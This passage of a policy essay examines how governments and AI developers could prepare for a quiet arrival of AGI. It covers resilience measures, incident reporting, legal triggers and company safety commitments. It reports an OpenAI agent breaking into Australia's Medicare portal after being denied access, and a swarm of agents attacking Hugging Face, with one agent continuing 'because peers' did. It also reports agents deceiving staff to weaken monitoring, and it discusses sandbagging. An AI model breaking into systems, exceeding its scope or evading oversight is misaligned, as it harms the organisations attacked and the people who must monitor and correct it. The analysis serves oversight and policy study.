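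Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia, which is in the top group of an international cybersecurity index. But only 15 percent of Australian government entities met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024. About 31 percent of Australian firms with ten or more employees had suffered cyberattacks, compared with an average of about 20 percent in rich countries. They also found no documented case of the government using a database of AI incidents, and suggested that it might lack a systematic view of AI failures, a suggestion that events the following year supported.

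The trial also exposed the framework's weaknesses. Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no overall score, because they had not defined how much resilience would be enough or collected the same data for other countries. Some indicators are crude. They used the number of software developers on the website GitHub, 1.8 million, as a stand-in for the number of cybersecurity professionals, which would overrate a country with many developers but few security specialists. Much of the health data came from the 2021 edition of the Global Health Security Index. An earlier edition ranked the United States first in the world shortly before COVID-19, which the country handled badly.

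Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control over AI but left it out because nobody had defined it well enough to measure. The framework is therefore most useful for finding ordinary weaknesses. The 15 percent figure is a reason to fix government computers regardless of what one believes about AGI.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

Until September 2026, Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, had an old web portal where researchers could look up statistics. In June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was using the portal to research medical spending. When the portal denied it access to some information, the agent broke in and read public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively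 minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the events in Australian time. Some other accounts date the breach to 18 June because of the time difference.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
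|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
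| 10 November | The government publishes 18 recommendations | 144 |

The portal stayed open for 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. Services Australia then took five days to close the portal.

Ordinary monitoring at OpenAI and Services Australia didn't catch the agent. OpenAI found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face in July led it to review billions of past agent runs. Services Australia didn't find it at all. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

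Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying he had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI also chose a poor way to give notice. It sent the email at 2.42 in the morning to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff began checking that the weakness was real after the weekend, on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday and had the portal offline by six that evening.

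The agency was slower to decide who else should be involved. It rated the incident low impact and treated it as an ordinary website vulnerability. The AI Safety Institute heard of it on the ninth day after OpenAI's email, when a minister's representative asked the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, whether anyone had told the institute. He replied that the agency had first worked on verifying and fixing the problem. That order was sensible for fixing the vulnerability, since staff can do that without knowing who exploited it. But an agent that breaks in without instructions may do the same elsewhere, and people who understand AI systems were needed to find out whether it had.

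The tabled messages also show a reluctance to go public. The minister's staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach, and McDonald planned to ask the company not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. An agency has good reasons to keep a weakness secret until it is fixed. After that, secrecy mostly protects the agency and the company from embarrassment, and it leaves other organisations that the same agents may have visited without a warning.

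Containment and recovery were fairly easy here because there was no sign that the agent still had access, and few Australians depend on a portal for aggregate statistics. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, asked for the data to move to a newer government platform. The agency disconnected a minor service within a day of confirming a problem, but we can't infer from this how it would cope if an agent were still active inside the system that pays doctors.

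The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its AI review but did not release the findings behind them, so outsiders can't check which failures it is trying to correct. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) announces in its headline that Australia will require companies to report AI incidents, but the recommendation it quotes is only to "consider" doing so. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) confirms that no new duty exists yet.

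The failure was in learning of the incident. It occurred inside OpenAI, in the agency's own monitoring, and in communication between the two. A quiet transition could produce many more such failures, because a system may read information it shouldn't, or make slightly wrong decisions, without disrupting any service.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, detected its intruders itself. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. That was nine days after the attack began, about a tenth of the time that the Medicare portal stayed open.

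The comparison is a little unfair to the Australians, because hundreds of agents attacking a company are easier to notice than one agent reading files on an old portal, and a software company probably has better engineers. Still, even Hugging Face made its announcement four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Hugging Face could see that it had been attacked, but the records needed to work out who did it and why were at OpenAI.

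METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) quotes one agent's written reasoning from that investigation. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task but continued, partly because it saw "peers doing it". Großmann argues that checking each system cannot make AI safe once and for all, because groups of systems may behave in ways that no single system would, and that institutions therefore have to keep adapting. One can accept this argument without accepting his larger claim that AI alignment is unsolvable.

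He adds that rare failures become common at a large scale. An agent that broke into something once in ten million runs would do it a hundred times in a billion. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Information Age reports that the review was costing OpenAI more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to work through roughly 50,000 terabytes of data. Few governments could afford such a search, and they don't hold the records, so outsiders depend on developers here too.

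### The comparison with cybersecurity

In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI compared the task to the growth of cybersecurity. Engineers, firms and governments built up encryption, technical standards, monitoring and emergency response teams, which together reduced the internet's risks to a level people could live with. No single law or company achieved this. OpenAI wants a similar field to develop for AI, with help from national governments.

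History supports part of this. The United States set up its first computer emergency response team in 1988, after a program called the Morris worm disabled a large share of the computers on the internet. People working in computer security then learned from thousands of smaller failures. A bank whose customers lost money knew something was wrong, could find out how it happened and could often prevent a repeat.

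However, cybersecurity has had almost four decades to develop, and in 2024 only 15 percent of Australian government entities met the requirements. OpenAI expects AI to become far more capable in much less time. Defenders also learned mostly from attacks that someone noticed. If AI gradually took over decisions from people, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, there would be no obvious loss, such as missing money, for anyone to report.

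The comparison also suits OpenAI because it implies that everyone else should share the work of making AI safe. At the hearing, Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites from AI agents. This was odd advice from a company whose own agent had just got into one of those websites, but he was right that other people will send agents into websites deliberately.

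### Plans and exercises

Many institutions already have incident response plans. According to figures from the Australian National Audit Office, 82 percent of the government entities surveyed said they had one. These were self-assessments, and the plans may not have been tested. Before the Medicare breach, the auditors examined Services Australia and found its management of cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to CyberMaterial. The agency agreed to ten recommendations.

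The Department of Home Affairs' *Policy Advisory*, online by late May 2026, also warned agencies that frontier AI makes known weaknesses and old systems more dangerous, and predicted a "vulnerability storm". About a month later, an agent got into an old government system. The advisory described the danger well, but an agency can't replace its old systems in a month.

Exercises can show whether a response plan works before it is needed. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States advised organisations to test their response plans and train their teams, Cyber Daily reports. Usually, a facilitator tells officials that an attack has taken place, and they discuss what each would do. This can expose disputes over who is in charge. If officials from Services Australia had rehearsed an AI incident, someone might have asked when to contact the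 AI Safety Institute.

But such an exercise begins when the facilitator announces the attack, and in the Medicare case the announcement was what went wrong. A better test, which would cost almost nothing, would be to send a realistic warning to the public inbox in the middle of the night, without telling the staff, and time how long it takes to reach each person who should know. A harder test would be to let an agent act freely on a copy of an old portal and see whether the agency's monitoring detects it. Even good results would be reassuring only about incidents like those the organisers had imagined, and people may make bolder decisions when nothing real will break.

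Plans for responding to a loss of control over an AI system are at an earlier stage. Britain has a National Risk Register and a Resilience Action Plan, which set out how the government assesses its readiness for the most serious threats of all kinds. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on preparing for emergencies in which people lose control of AI. Gandhi and colleagues cite it as early work in a field that doesn't yet have definitions they can use. A plan would at least have to settle who may order a company to shut down a system that only its own staff use, whom that person calls at night, and how anyone outside the company would confirm that the system was off. The Australian documents deal with a much simpler case, in which the agent had already gone.

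In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes a routine for ministries, courts and regulators. They would keep track of what AI can do, rank its uses by risk and by how easily people can reverse a mistake, and combine several safeguards in case one fails. They would redesign jobs around the technology so that it is clear who may overrule it. They would also decide in advance which events call for stricter controls, and review everything, including near misses, every three or six months. A rule triggered by any unauthorised entry by an AI agent could have brought in the AI Safety Institute on 15 September, when staff confirmed the weakness, instead of on the 19th. This would have saved only four days out of 92, because a rule can't take effect until somebody learns of the event. The routine is Xavier's synthesis of other people's work, and no institution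 has tested it.

### What needs a view of AGI

Much of this preparation would be worthwhile even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Gandhi and colleagues recall that in July 2024 a faulty software update from the American company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media, with losses of more than a billion Australian dollars. No AI was involved, but backup systems and a practised response would have helped just as they would against an AI agent. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* consists mostly of advice that a security officer could have given organisations ten years ago, such as installing security updates promptly, replacing or isolating old systems, and reviewing plans for incidents and recovery.

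People who disagree completely about AGI can therefore agree on this part of the preparation, and they would lose little by doing it if AGI never came. The obstacle is that the work is dull and competes for money with services that voters can see, and a quiet transition would not make it seem more urgent.

Other capacities are worth having only on some views of where AI is going. Suppose a ministry spends $20 million a year to keep 200 officials in practice at work that AI could do more cheaply, so that it can switch the AI off if necessary. Most of this money is wasted if AI remains a dependable tool, but if the ministry one day finds that it can't trust the system, those officials may be its only way to do the work without it. Outside evaluators at AI companies, a legal power to shut down internal systems and limits on what AI may decide for a government are similar, since each costs money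 or slows down useful work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this choice an "evidence dilemma". A government may commit itself to measures that don't work if it acts early, or leave people unprotected if it waits for proof. Xavier proposes choosing arrangements that remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or speeds up. Monitoring AI's abilities comes closest to meeting that standard, because it is fairly cheap and can help a government decide when to start paying for other measures, provided that the monitoring covers unreleased systems.

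### When the system is stronger than its defenders

All these measures might fail against a system better than every human expert at hacking, persuasion and planning. It could find weaknesses faster than people could repair them, talk an employee into giving it access, and foresee the response plan. On this view, work on resilience is reassuring but useless against the danger that matters most.

iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that attacks that used to take days can now take hours. Services Australia needed four days from seeing the email to disconnecting the portal, so an attacker working in hours would have finished long before then. An institution can respond faster by deciding beforehand which systems staff, or even software, may disconnect at the first sign of an attack. This would sometimes shut down a healthy service by mistake,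 which is acceptable for a statistics portal but could be deadly for an ambulance line.

Some protections work even if the attacker is smarter than the defender. An AI system can't hack a paper ballot or a generator with no network connection, although it might persuade a person to tamper with them. A hospital with paper records and its own power supply can keep treating patients after an attack, even if nobody understands how the attack worked.

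Defenders can use strong AI too. Bernardi and colleagues note that the models available to most people may lag behind the best ones, so a government could use the best to find and repair weaknesses before criminals discover them. The Australian advisory tells agencies that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected. That is reasonable while so many agencies lack basic security, but it may not stay true. A government's lead should help a great deal against criminals with older models, but much less if the danger comes from the newest system itself, as it did when OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. Defenders would then have no stronger model to use, and other copies of the same model might share its faults.

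The objection holds for irreversible harm. Recovery requires living people and institutions that they still control. If a superintelligence were determined and able to resist human control, backups and emergency teams would not be enough, and safety would depend on not building it until people knew how to control it. Bernardi and colleagues accept that some damage may be permanent and recommend adaptation as a complement to controls on AI systems.

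But the AI systems of the next few years are not all-powerful, and they will often do harm through known weaknesses. Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated", yet it went unnoticed for weeks. If institutions learned of such incidents within days, they would have evidence of how AI systems behave unsupervised. They would need that evidence to persuade a government to stop a company from building something more dangerous.

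## Law: rules that need something to set them off

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why societies struggle to control new technologies. While a technology is young, lawmakers can still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify interfering. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). A city council in 1910 could easily have kept cars out of the centre but had little reason to. By 1970 smog and traffic deaths had given it a reason, but many residents needed a car to get to work.

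A quiet transition makes the dilemma worse because its effects become known later. Imagine a welfare ministry that lets AI decide 2 percent of its claims in the first year and doubles that share every year. Auditors notice a pattern of wrong refusals in the fifth year, when AI decides 32 percent of claims, and the legislature takes two more years to pass a law. By then AI decides every claim, and the officials who used to decide them have left. If the legislature had instead passed the law at the start, to apply once AI decided 8 percent of claims, the law would have taken effect in the third year, while the ministry still had most of its staff.

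The 8 percent is a trigger, which is an observable condition set in advance that brings a rule into force. Triggers let lawmakers argue about a rule before they need it.

Slow diffusion also slows entrenchment, however. A law firm that has hardly reorganised its work around AI can stop using it without much trouble. A quiet transition may therefore give lawmakers more years in which AI is easy to control, though they would see less reason to act. AI companies become entrenched sooner, because they rebuild their research around their own systems, raise money and hire lobbyists long before ordinary firms change.

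*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions Collingridge's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about time fits AI poorly, since a new model arrives every few months and gives lawmakers another early stage. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the tension between knowledge and control goes deeper than Collingridge described, and cites other scholars who emphasise uncertainty more than timing. Waiting does not always give lawmakers the knowledge they need. For example, economists still disagree about whether AI caused the fall in young people's employment.

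To retain some control over technology, Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can correct, and managing entrenchment as it happens. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars who cite his dilemma often neglect much of this advice. The advice suggests that a law on AI should apply early but be easy to tighten or relax.

### Six possible triggers

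A legal duty could be triggered by a declaration of AGI, an amount of training compute, a tested capability, a level of company revenue, an observed harm or a fixed date.

| Trigger | What someone measures | Who decides | How a company could avoid it | Would it work in a quiet transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of AGI | Whether a system meets the chosen definition | The developer or an expert panel | Say nothing, or dispute the definition | Poorly |
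| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | The developer counts and a regulator checks | Train more efficiently | Yes, until the number is out of date |
| Tested capability | Performance on chosen tasks | Whoever runs the tests | Test badly, or keep the model from testers | Yes, if testers see unreleased models |
| Company revenue | Yearly sales | Accountants | Sell little or nothing | Only for companies with products |
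| Observed harm | Deaths, injuries or financial damage | A regulator or court | Hide the event or dispute its cause | Usually too late |
| Fixed date | The calendar | The legislature | Lobby for a delay | Yes, but the date may be wrong |

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model. American proposals often set the threshold for their rules at 10<sup>26</sup>, which about 29,000 chips would reach in 100 days if each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. A developer has to plan a training run of that size, so it can tell a regulator before the model exists. A rule with this threshold can take effect without anyone agreeing on what AGI is or waiting for the economy to change.

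But compute is only a rough guide to ability. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the estimate that Stix and colleagues used, a developer could match a 10<sup>26</sup> model two years later with

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The law would no longer cover the new model, even though it would be just as capable. A regulator can lower the threshold, but the law would then cover more and more companies that are nowhere near the frontier.

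Capability tests measure something much closer to what lawmakers care about, but scores depend heavily on the software around a model, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. OpenAI also lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use, among the abilities it is still learning to measure. A company that wanted to stay below a legal threshold would have little reason to test its models thoroughly.

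Accountants can measure revenue well, and a rule triggered by revenue spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue is not a measure of AI. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has a safe superintelligence, could build AGI before it had any sales to trigger the rule.

A rule that takes effect only after harm is observed rests on the strongest evidence, but it comes too late to prevent that harm. It also suits sudden disasters better than gradual losses. If a million workers each lost $5,000 a year in wages, the total would be $5 billion a year, but a regulator would have no single event to investigate, and lost wages are not property damage.

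A law with a fixed start date needs no signal to trigger it, which is an advantage if AGI's arrival produces none. But a legislature can move the date. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024, postponed its start to June 2026, and replaced it in May with a law based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

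A date can also end a rule too early. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's audit and disclosure requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. If the law had taken effect at the start of 2027, they would have lapsed at the start of 2030, around when Hassabis expects AGI.

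### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on a declaration of AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through the companies' own statements.

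The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Willison remarks that an agreement that depends on knowing when this has happened needs a more concrete definition. OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived, and an early declaration would benefit OpenAI because it would get its technology back. Microsoft would lose out, so it had a strong reason to argue that AGI was still some way off.

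In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a more concrete definition. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition avoided the argument over what intelligence is and protected Microsoft, which could not lose its rights until OpenAI was able to pay it.

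The sum makes little sense as a definition of AGI. A company could reach it by selling advertising around a mediocre chatbot, or build a machine that did any desk job and miss it for years because customers were slow to buy. The word "able" is also open to dispute, since someone has to forecast the profits a system could make. In a quiet transition, a trigger based on profit would depend on how widely the technology was used, so it would go off long after the technology arrived.

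In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI (Microsoft, 2025). If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before any declaration, it would have to keep its models under compute thresholds set far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

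In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they dropped both. Under the terms announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from those words that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, interprets them the same way.

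The two companies, with good lawyers and a lot of money at stake, replaced the AGI trigger in their contract with dates. They were renegotiating the whole partnership, and OpenAI also gained the freedom to sell its products through any cloud provider, so the difficulty of defining AGI is too simple an explanation for the change. According to The Decoder, both companies said the new terms offered more clarity and predictability. A business can hardly plan around a payment that might stop whenever its partner announces AGI, even if the announcement is accurate.

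In September Brockman said of AGI, "I think we're there" (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Under the terms in force five months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel and might have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research. By September, OpenAI lost nothing by saying that AGI had arrived. If a law attached heavy duties to such declarations, companies would probably stop making them. An independent panel would help only if it could start its own inquiry, and under the 2025 terms the panel had to wait for OpenAI to declare AGI.

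### The laws now in force

No major law on AI depends on a declaration of AGI. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

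Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself. According to The Next Web, it can do so if a developer's documentation is insufficient or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert, and it can demand access to the model through its programming interface or to the source code. These are strong powers, but they apply to models already on the market. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be during training. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and its recitals leave out purely internal uses that do not affect people's rights or a product sold to others. A company that kept AGI for its own research might therefore have few obligations to the Commission.

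California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates more of what a developer does internally. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from using models internally, and must send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of that internal risk, normally every three months. A developer has to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others.

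SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or harm on that scale, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. One important exception is that a developer must also report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That looks like the kind of event the exception is meant to cover, but OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the risk had become materially greater.

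California also imposes its heavy duties only on developers that pass both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. A laboratory without products could pass the compute threshold and still not have to report to the state on internal use. Applying the duties to developers that pass either threshold would close this gap, but it would also burden small companies that had trained only one big model.

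As introduced in 2025, another California proposal, SB 813, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and given developers who earned a certificate some protection from lawsuits. The process would start only when a developer chose to apply, so it is an incentive more than a duty. A company that neither sold its model nor feared a lawsuit would have little reason to apply.

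New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with the governor brought it close to California's law, so it probably covers internal use in much the same way, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. Illinois has joined them with SB 315. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that analysts at the law firm DLA Piper thought the duties for large developers in the Obernolte–Trahan draft drew on all three states' laws.

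The federal government relies on voluntary measures. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. These tests are a decent trigger for a quiet transition, because an outsider picks them and companies can't train for them. But developers have no duty to act when a model qualifies. The order rules out compulsory licensing, and when Brockman said that the government had asked for no changes to Astra, The Next Web pointed out that the release didn't need the government's approval.

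*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 September leading AI executives and Donald Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month, signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could apply to systems that a company has not released, since an auditor inside the company need not wait for a launch. But no court can enforce the accord, and a company can leave it when it becomes inconvenient. In the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two binding safety bills through Congress.

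### What has changed since October

Most of the new activity has produced proposals. On 16 October three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents, such as limiting the agents' access to networks and keeping monitoring systems out of their reach. The practices cover the period before release, which most of the law neglects, but they are voluntary. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

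The Federal Trade Commission can investigate OpenAI and Anthropic without a new law. Lau and colleagues report that it has demanded documents on security incidents and safeguards as part of an inquiry into possible breaches of consumer protection law. General laws like this apply whether or not anyone has built AGI, but they help only when consumers are at risk, so they are poorly suited to a system that only its developer uses.

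In October Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill among a few congressional offices. Under the bill, outside evaluators would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department could then ask a court to block a model, but only if the risk of a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. The bill's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage are close to those in SB 53, and the cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The Obernolte–Trahan draft used nearly the same numbers to define the risks a company must plan for. That duty to plan can apply all the time, whereas the power to block a model would almost never apply in a quiet transition because it requires an imminent catastrophe. When it did apply, a judge might have only days to decide.

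Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the bill could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company would reconsider the risk thresholds. The criticism is fair, particularly because Amodei had asked in June for an agency that could block a release from its first day.

The most relevant proposal for internal deployment would revise the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. The original bill covers developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would require them to publish safety information, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)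 reports that Trahan now wants to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. What a company does with its models before selling them would trigger these rules, so they could work even if the company never released its AGI. Auditors would still need a way to tell how much of the research AI was doing.

The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas of safety. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead keep stricter state laws and override weaker ones. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had objected to freezing state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, wants one national standard because conflicting rules are especially costly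 for small firms. His concern is reasonable for rules about products, but weaker for rules that apply to a handful of very large developers.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That makes a federal law more likely but far from certain. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 votes in a full House. Obernolte has not endorsed the revision, and Trahan had not published its full text by the end of November. For now, a developer's strongest duties regarding unreleased systems come from the states and its own promises.

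### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a certain precaution if a model has a certain ability. A developer might promise, for example, not to release a model that can help a beginner make a known biological weapon until the developer has reliable safeguards against misuse. People who expect such a model next spring can sign the same promise as people who think it is twenty years away. The promise can also cover a model that nobody outside the company has seen, which makes it attractive if AGI is likely to arrive with little visible impact.

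In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its best-known commitment of this kind, a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change makes the condition depend on other companies too. If two laboratories had equally dangerous models, only one with a comfortable lead would have to stop. If every company adopted the rule, at most one would pause, and in a close race none would. Anthropic's reasoning is easy to understand, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. It is also consistent with Amodei's call in September for companies to slow down together. But the company could remove the promise when keeping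 it began to look like a disadvantage, and no law prevented this.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

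Under the framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of Critical models until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The company had defined the trigger in detail but left much of the response to be decided later. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High for cyberattacks. By 7 August it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

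On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was also rewriting the framework. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared Astra Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. Business customers had access two days later.

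There was meaningful evidence that OpenAI kept its promise. It delayed parts of the work and restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for the older model. Other defences would still have to catch the remaining 8.5 percent.

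But OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra. It continued smaller projects under stricter controls between the first warning and the formal rating. The wording arguably allowed this, because the company did not call Astra Critical until it believed that it had adequate safeguards. However, a company that decides both when a model crosses the threshold and which safeguards are enough can always make the two decisions at the same time, so that the halt never takes effect.

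An observed harm seems to have prompted the clearest pause at least as much as a tested capability did. In its September account, OpenAI attributed the two-week pause in certain training to the attack on Hugging Face, after which it wanted to make its training systems more secure. Its August statement had mentioned both the attack and the abilities of Astra, which was not involved in the attack. A transition to AGI with little visible impact would involve fewer incidents that could prompt such a pause.

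A few weeks later OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the company's words, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). So internal standards can hold back a product that would have earned money. This is good evidence that OpenAI takes them seriously, but outsiders can't learn from it where the bar is or whether the company will keep it there.

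The self-improvement threshold matters most for a quiet transition. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if it helped produce a new generation of models in about four weeks, a fifth of the time this took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". If "several" means three, the company could build about three new generations before the second condition was met. In those 13 weeks it would make as much progress as in 65 weeks at the 2024 speed. OpenAI calls this condition a lagging indicator and intends the first to give earlier warning. But people would have to agree on what makes a research scientist superhuman, and under OpenAI's framework the people who decide all work for the company or sit on its board.

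## Income support: measures for a loss of work that is hard to see

Income support also needs a trigger, usually the loss of a job. A laid-off American worker files a claim with her state, which checks her recent earnings and pays her part of her old wage, usually for up to 26 weeks, while she looks for work. Her claim also enters the statistics, so officials learn of a wave of layoffs within weeks.

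Officials would learn much less from unemployment claims about a quiet transition than about a visible one. A graduate whom no firm hires has no recent earnings, so she usually can't claim. A designer whose employer cuts his week from five days to four still has a job, as does a translator who earns 15 percent less because she now corrects a machine's drafts. Even among people with no work, most are not eligible for benefits, according to the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for a more generous system.

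### A loss that the unemployment rate could miss

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much could go unnoticed. Suppose that unemployment is 4 percent and that the occupations most exposed to AI hold 3 percent of all jobs. Over a year, employers stop replacing people who leave these occupations, which shrink by 20 percent. The economy loses

0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent of its jobs.

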